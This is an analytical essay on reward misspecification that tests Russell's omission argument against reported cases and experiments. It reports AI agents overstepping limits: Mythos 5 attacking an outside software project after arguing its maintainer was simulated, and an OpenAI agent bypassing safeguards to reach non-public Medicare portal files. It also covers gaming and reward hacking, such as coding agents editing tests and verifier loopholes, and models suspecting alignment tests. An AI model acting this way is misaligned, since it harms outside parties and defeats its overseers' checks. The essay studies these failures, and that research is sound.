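The models' written reasoning suggests that a known harm can drop out of a decision because the model doesn't bring it up or because it argues the harm away. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When models did mention such harm, they often argued it away. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues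 listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as motivated reasoning, most likely in the service of finishing the task, because honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic points out that safeguards for a model that overlooks a harm may not suit one that sees the harm and acts anyway. Better information may help the first model. In an assessment of other security incidents, Anthropic calls the second model's failing recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

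This is close to what we would expect from Russell's argument if training rewarded finishing tasks and rarely penalised harm to outsiders. The replay doesn't show that such training was the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured task completion, but they had no access to its details and call their evidence indirect. They also had to rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

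### Equal scores for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an outside party that the model was able but not permitted to attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
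| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly explained that an attack would not work. A reward based on behaviour in these scenarios would be the same for both models. They might behave differently in a setting where attacks are easier, just as two rewards that agree in the building with the fixed pump disagree on the new machine.

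The table also shows that Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, so developers may be able to train the fault away. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it said that the responses from its tools were fabricated.

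### Habits and principles

The case against applying Russell's argument to language models starts with evidence that their good behaviour may come mostly from training other than reinforcement learning. In an informal research update, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind took a model that had only been pretrained on general data and gave it Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from these two stages and not from others such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

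If it does hold more widely, a gap in the reward matters less for a language model than it did for the floor robot, which had only its reward to guide it. A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits that already cover most of what the reward omits. This fits Pope's objection that a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the quantity it was trained on. The habits last only as long as later training doesn't reward the model for dropping them, which is most likely to happen on long, difficult tasks with a reward for success.

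Written principles can also cover things their authors never pictured. A weighted sum needs separate terms for vases, sockets and walls, but "do not damage people's property" covers all three and other property too. None of the hand-written rewards in the earlier examples covered unlisted items this way. But a principle applies only when the model recognizes that a case falls under it. Mythos 5 got around the rule against harming people without rejecting it, by reasoning that the maintainer was not a person.

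*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, gives some of the best evidence that training in principles can carry over to new situations. When a model was trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

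Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Patching each fault as it appears has much the same result as adding a penalty for each kind of vase. Teaching a model the reasons behind good conduct seems to generalize to more situations.

How much further is uncertain, because the drop to about zero was on one test, and a fictional dilemma is easy to recognize as a moral question. The cybersecurity task looked like a technical one, and in many of the attacking runs the model's reasoning contained no discussion of harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A harder test of Kutasov and colleagues' method would be to train a model on reasons and principles, then give it a long task in which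 the quickest approach harms an outsider and nobody mentions ethics.

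## How many recorded side effects and exploits this explains

Russell's argument describes one way a reward can go wrong. To judge how many recorded failures it accounts for, we can ask four questions about the quantity that came to harm, such as the condition of the floorboards:

1. Absence: did the designed reward leave the quantity out?
2. Constancy: had the quantity stayed the same in the design environments, whatever the agent did?
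3. Coupling: did changing it in the harmful direction raise the designed reward?
4. Repair: would a term for the quantity, or a rule holding it fixed, have prevented the harm?

The floor robot on its new machine meets all four conditions. Its reward leaves out water damage, the damage was the same under every policy in the old building, using more water earns more reward, and a damage term would have kept the flow down. Lavaland also meets all four, though its builders designed it to.

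A case shows the full mechanism if all four answers are yes. If only the constancy answer is no, the case still supports the extremes claim but not the omission claim, because the designer could have seen the quantity change.

The design environments include the ones the designer imagines. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes people who choose a reward based on how they picture the task and the robot's abilities. If a designer believes the pump has one speed, the flow is constant in every situation she considers, even if the real pump has ten speeds. The paper also proves that sometimes no single reward meets her expectations both in the world as she pictures it and in the robot's world. In those cases, any reward that worked on the real robot would look wrong to her. The repair question is therefore whether a term would have worked, not whether she would have accepted it.

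### Failures with other causes

Sometimes the designer knows that an outcome is bad but has no easy way to score it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, because a phone probably belongs to somebody. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot can't ask very often. The designer knows exactly what she wants here, and lost property varies from day to day, so the variable that is hard to score is not a constant.

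In other cases the reward depends on the right quantity, but through a faulty measurement. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a 5-by-5 world with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or it can cover dirt with a rug. The intended reward counts deliveries to the bin, but the designed reward counts the cells that don't read as dirty, which include covered ones. Covering all four cells gives the same reading as vacuuming them and saves the agent at least three trips to the bin. The designer needs a better sensor to reward cleanliness as she intended.

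A reward can also rely on a correlation that breaks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, and s is some feature that the preference data happened to reward. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows q. Suppose a careful answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0, and a confident but sloppy one has q = 0.3 and s = 1. With α = 0.7, the careful answer scores 0.63 and the sloppy one 0.51. With α = 0.5, they score 0.45 and 0.65, so training favours the sloppy answer. The paper gives its own example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. The reward does include q, but it fails because it also includes s, which it shouldn't.

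Wrong weights are another cause. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, but the designed reward gives 1 point for each. The robot therefore prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are really worth 2.5 points together, to cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth 3. If the kitchen were really worth 2 points, the designed reward would rank these two options correctly.

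In the same example, an omission can be harmless. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1 point and the reward leaves out the kitchen. The robot may be indifferent between two sets of rooms when one is better, but it never prefers the worse set. If the reward leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot prefers the attic alone to the kitchen and bedroom together. The paper's rule of thumb is that a designer can safely leave out details that together matter less than any single detail she includes.

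A trained system may also pursue a goal that differs from its reward. If the dirt in the old building always lay along the walls, the floor robot might learn to follow walls. In a building with dirt in the middle of the rooms, it would keep to the edges and earn less reward than it could. Coupling doesn't explain this failure, because the bad behaviour lowers the designed reward. Adding a term to the reward might not help, although more training in the new building might. Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project could have this kind of cause, or the system's reward may never have penalized harm to outsiders.

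Finally, some exploits come from plain errors in the simulator. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded an agent in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents collected a high reward by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. The obvious remedy is to fix the simulator.

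### Eight cases

The table applies the four questions to eight cases. The first column names the harmed quantity after the colon.

| Case | Absent? | Constant? | Coupled? | Repair? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circled for points: finishing the race | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a large enough term | Broken correlation |
| Vacuum that ejected dust to collect it again: a clean floor | Yes | No, though ejected dust may have been | Yes | Yes | Broken correlation or the full mechanism |
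| Hide-and-seek agents that ran away: staying in the play area | Yes | Not known | Yes | Yes | Possibly the full mechanism |
| Treatment policies that chose higher doses: harm from treatment | Mostly | No | Probably | Probably | A known cost left out |
| Coding agents that alter tests: working code | No, tests stand in for it | No | Yes | Partly | Faulty measurement |
| AppWorld's checks: data outside the request | Yes, in some tasks | Only in correct runs | No | Yes | Error in the checks |
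| WorkArena's checks: data outside the request | No, but the check can fail | Only in correct runs | No | Yes | Faulty measurement |
| Breach of a Medicare portal: access limits | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

These cases support the extremes claim better than the omission claim. In five of the eight, changing the quantity raised the reward, or probably did. None of the eight clearly involves a quantity that was constant while the designer was writing the reward.

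Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the boat and the vacuum cleaner as known examples of reward hacking. The boat, in a racing game, went in circles to collect points instead of winning. In ordinary play, points and progress presumably rose together, which would have made points look like a good reward. The cancellation argument would apply if the difference between points and progress had been constant, but real players are unlikely to have kept it constant.

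A bonus for finishing would have to be large to change the boat's behaviour. Suppose a full lap earns 200 points and ends the game, while circling a few targets that keep reappearing earns 180 points a minute. Ten minutes of circling earns 1,800 points, so the bonus has to exceed 1,600. If the game has no time limit and later points count in full, no finite bonus is enough.

A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust ejects what it has collected so that it can collect more. The example is an illustration from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, so there is no record of what the design environments contained. Subtracting released dust from the reward would remove the incentive, because collecting a gram and releasing it again would then earn nothing.

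The hide-and-seek case is a real experiment, which Pan and colleagues summarize. The reward had no penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiding agents learned to run from the seekers endlessly. The designers may have pictured only games inside the area, in which case this would be an example of the full mechanism, but we can't tell from the summary.

### Higher doses

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) trained treatment policies on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, patients on ventilators and patients on dialysis. They write that rewards for such policies rarely take the treatment itself into account. Policies trained on standard rewards tended to choose higher doses than policies trained on the paper's reward, which penalizes more intense treatment. The training used old records, so no patient received these doses.

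Doses varied in the data. For sepsis, the researchers sorted fluid volumes and drug doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible treatments. Doctors also know that too much treatment does harm, so a designer who leaves treatment intensity out of the reward has every opportunity to notice it.

The coupling is plausible because an aggressive treatment can improve a patient's readings immediately while its toxic effects appear later. But one of the standard rewards gives 100 points if the patient leaves intensive care alive and subtracts 100 if the patient dies there, so it penalizes an overdose that kills quickly but misses harm that appears after discharge. Xu, Habib and colleagues deliberately left later deaths out of that reward, arguing that an agent penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a mistake.

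The evidence for the repair is less clear than the table might suggest. Besides adding the cost term, the repaired reward gives less credit when measurements are old and less weight to stability as the stay gets longer. The published comparison changes all three at once, so it doesn't isolate how much the cost term lowers the doses.

### Tests and checks

Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the ways coding agents can exploit a reward. A developer who wants working code rewards code that passes tests, so an agent can get the reward by editing a failing test instead of fixing the program. Restoring the original tests before grading prevents this, but the agent can still write code that works only on the tested inputs.

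Whether the harmed quantity counts as constant depends on which quantity we choose. The test files would have been constant with earlier agents that never edited tests, but the quality of the code, which is what the developer cares about, varied all the time.

AppWorld and WorkArena are benchmarks for language-model agents. In AppWorld the agent operates simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena it uses business software through a browser. Programs check whether the agent has done the task, and some developers also use the outcomes of these checks as training rewards. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs, added an unrequested change to each, and ran the checks on the results.

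AppWorld's checks passed a confirmed unrequested change in 6 of 48 tasks, all from 2 of the 16 task templates. WorkArena's checks passed all 36 valid altered runs when called once after the agent had finished. Another 48 planned WorkArena comparisons produced no usable result. But when Abrich left work undone or entered wrong values, neither benchmark passed any run with an incorrect outcome.

This looks like the frame problem again, since the checks are more reliable at confirming what should change than what should stay the same. Correct runs make no extra changes, so someone who develops a check using only correct runs would never see one. The designers had thought of the problem, since AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends the kind of check that was missing, and WorkArena has a check for this purpose, though it often fails to detect the change. Adding one check to each affected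 AppWorld template rejected all six altered runs and still passed the correct ones.

An altered run that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training would neither discourage nor encourage the extra change, and its frequency would drift. Training could encourage the change if it came from a habit that also made the requested change more likely to succeed. Agents sometimes make such changes unprompted. In AppWorld's archive, 29 of the 249 relevant runs attempted the same kind of extra change, but all 29 failed the task's checks anyway.

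### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that one agent was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files.

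These facts fit Russell's argument, but they fit other explanations equally well. If the agent's reward covered only the research task, and the non-public files helped with that task, then respecting access limits was an unmentioned variable that would have lowered the reward. The agent might instead have misjudged which pages were open to it, or carried over a habit from earlier tasks. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the reward covered and whether the access raised it.

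If the breach happened during training, a reward for the research result could have reinforced the intrusion. An evaluation normally measures a model without changing it, so if the breach happened then, any incentive would have come from earlier training.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the model had bypassed safeguards. If the safeguards were OpenAI's, its developers had considered unauthorized access, and the answer to the constancy question is probably no. Safeguards belonging to the website would not be evidence of what the developers had in mind.

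### Nine rewards with known faults

Individual cases can't show how often a given fault does harm, because nobody records the faults that do none. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by building nine faulty rewards and reporting the results for all of them. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the intended one, using four simulators that covered traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the game Riverraid.

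They sorted the faults into three categories. A misweighted reward covers the same things as the intended reward but gives them the wrong importance. A reward with an ontological fault uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with a scope fault measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

They varied optimization strength mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, which ranged over a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulator. The last column below re-sorts their cases by whether the reward leaves out the affected variable, which their categories don't distinguish.

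| Fault in the designed reward | Category | Did larger networks do worse on the intended reward? | Left something out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic: penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | No |
| Traffic: average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Traffic: speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes, the other roads |
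| COVID-19: health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19: political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid: smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid: survival with few shots instead of game score | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes: health risk instead of total cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes, the cost of insulin |

Larger networks did worse in five of the nine cases, and abruptly so in four of them. The five cases were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological faults and the single fault of scope. They included all three cases in which the reward omitted a variable, but only two of the other six. This is what we would expect from Russell's argument. But nine cases are very few, the researchers chose them, and someone else might fill in the last column differently.

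The researchers deliberately left out all three quantities, which varied during training, so none was omitted because it was constant. In the COVID-19 simulator, for example, the agent can tighten or relax restrictions every day, across five levels. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it did well on everything its reward included. Pan and colleagues count the result as worse because restrictions imposed before there are visible signs of infection may provoke unrest. Someone less concerned about political consequences could reasonably prefer the larger network's policy.

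The diabetes case also depends on whose preferences define the intended reward. The larger network lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assume $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. By their calculation, the larger network's treatment cost more overall, but a patient who can easily afford insulin might still want that treatment.

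In the traffic case where the designed reward was average speed, larger networks stopped the cars they controlled from merging onto the highway. Suppose there are 20 cars, and one merging would slow the others so that they all average 27 miles an hour. If that car waits on the ramp instead, 19 cars do 30 and one does 0, for an average of 28.5. The reward is higher, but the passengers in the waiting car never get home. This is a broken correlation, because higher average speed usually goes with shorter commutes.

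### What the counts leave out

The figure of five in nine depends on how one makes an agent stronger. In Riverraid, when smooth movement had too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training improved both rewards at first and then did harm.

Stronger agents also sometimes did more harm without earning more designed reward. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the designed reward stayed about the same and the intended reward fell. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID-19 case. The extremes claim doesn't explain this pattern, although drift among policies with nearly equal scores might.

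Other counts measure something different. Abrich summarizes an experiment in which Sun made 110 harmful changes to the final states of successful runs in three benchmarks. The official checks caught 100, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in one benchmark. Abrich also cites a study in which leading models could exploit 323 (about 16 percent) of 1,968 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. This figure doesn't show why the tasks are exploitable.

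Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the model takes advantage of: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the environment itself. They call exploits of surface features the most common. A designer could have left a gap in any of these categories because a variable was constant, poorly measured or forgotten, so the categories don't correspond to causes.

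None of these counts shows whether a quantity missing from the reward had been constant in the design environments. So they can't be used to separate constancy from the other reasons a reward omits a quantity, or to calculate what percentage of cases the full mechanism explains.

### Which cases people collect

Lists of striking failures can't supply that percentage either, because people write up failures that surprise them, and a quantity that never varied during design is especially likely to cause a surprise. Suppose 1,000 rewards each have a harmful gap, and in 300 of them the missing quantity was constant during design. If people write up 10 percent of those 300 and 2 percent of the other 700, the list will contain 30 cases where the quantity was constant and 14 where it wasn't. The constant cases then make up 68 percent of the list but only 30 percent of the gaps.

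The record may also be biased against side effects, because they can be harder to notice than exploits. A boat going in circles is obvious to anyone watching, whereas an agent that finishes its task and alters an unrelated record looks successful. Abrich points out that an audit can't find such a change by comparing scores, since the score is the same. In a benchmark that Abrich cites, the AI judge that did best on bad side effects identified the type of mistake in only 24.1 percent of 232 such runs. Side effects may therefore be more common than exploits and still make up a small share of recorded cases.

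Marklund and colleagues say that most examples of reward hacking in earlier work were benign, and that designers can usually fix the problem by changing the objective. This counts against treating the record as a list of near-disasters. It is weaker evidence about what more capable agents would do, because most of the examples come from games and small simulations, where even the most extreme setting harms nobody. We would expect such a record whether or not strong optimization is dangerous in the wider world.

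The remark that changing the objective usually works is consistent with a yes to the repair question, but several causes would give the same answer. For example, a larger weight fixes a misweighting, and a better sensor fixes a bad measurement. A successful change to the reward shows that the reward was at fault, but not whether the fault was an omission.

### Redescribing any failure as an omission

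The absence question has a similar weakness, because anyone can find a missing variable after the fact. Let R be the designed reward and U the intended one, and define

m = U − R

Then U = R + m, so the designed reward is always the intended reward with m left out. For the floor robot, m is −5w², the water damage. But the same subtraction works for every other fault. If the designer types 2w when she means 20w, m is 18w, so one could describe even a typing error as a forgotten quantity.

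Wang and colleagues define a proxy gap as the true objective minus the reward used in training. They treat wordiness, flattery, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting it. This is a useful way to group these behaviors, but it isn't evidence for Russell's argument, because any two rewards that differ have such a gap.

Asking whether a quantity is missing from the reward is informative only if we can define and measure that quantity without referring to the intended reward. Damage to floorboards qualifies, since an inspector can measure it without knowing the reward. Ideally, someone should also predict which way the agent will push the quantity before seeing what the agent does. Experimenters can then hold the quantity fixed and check whether the harm disappears.

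The constancy question also needs a restriction: the missing quantity can't be the new behaviour itself. Any behaviour that first appears after deployment was constant at zero beforehand, including the number of times the boat circled, the number of tests edited and the amount of dust ejected. Without the restriction, every surprise would count as a case of constancy.

It is safer to ask what people cared about before the failure. The vacuum cleaner's owner wanted a clean floor, and the amount of dirt on the floor varied every day. Described this way, the vacuum is an example of a broken correlation, because collecting dust used to go with removing dirt. It is an example of the full mechanism only if we choose ejected dust as the quantity missing from the reward, and nobody would have thought to name that before the machine began ejecting dust.
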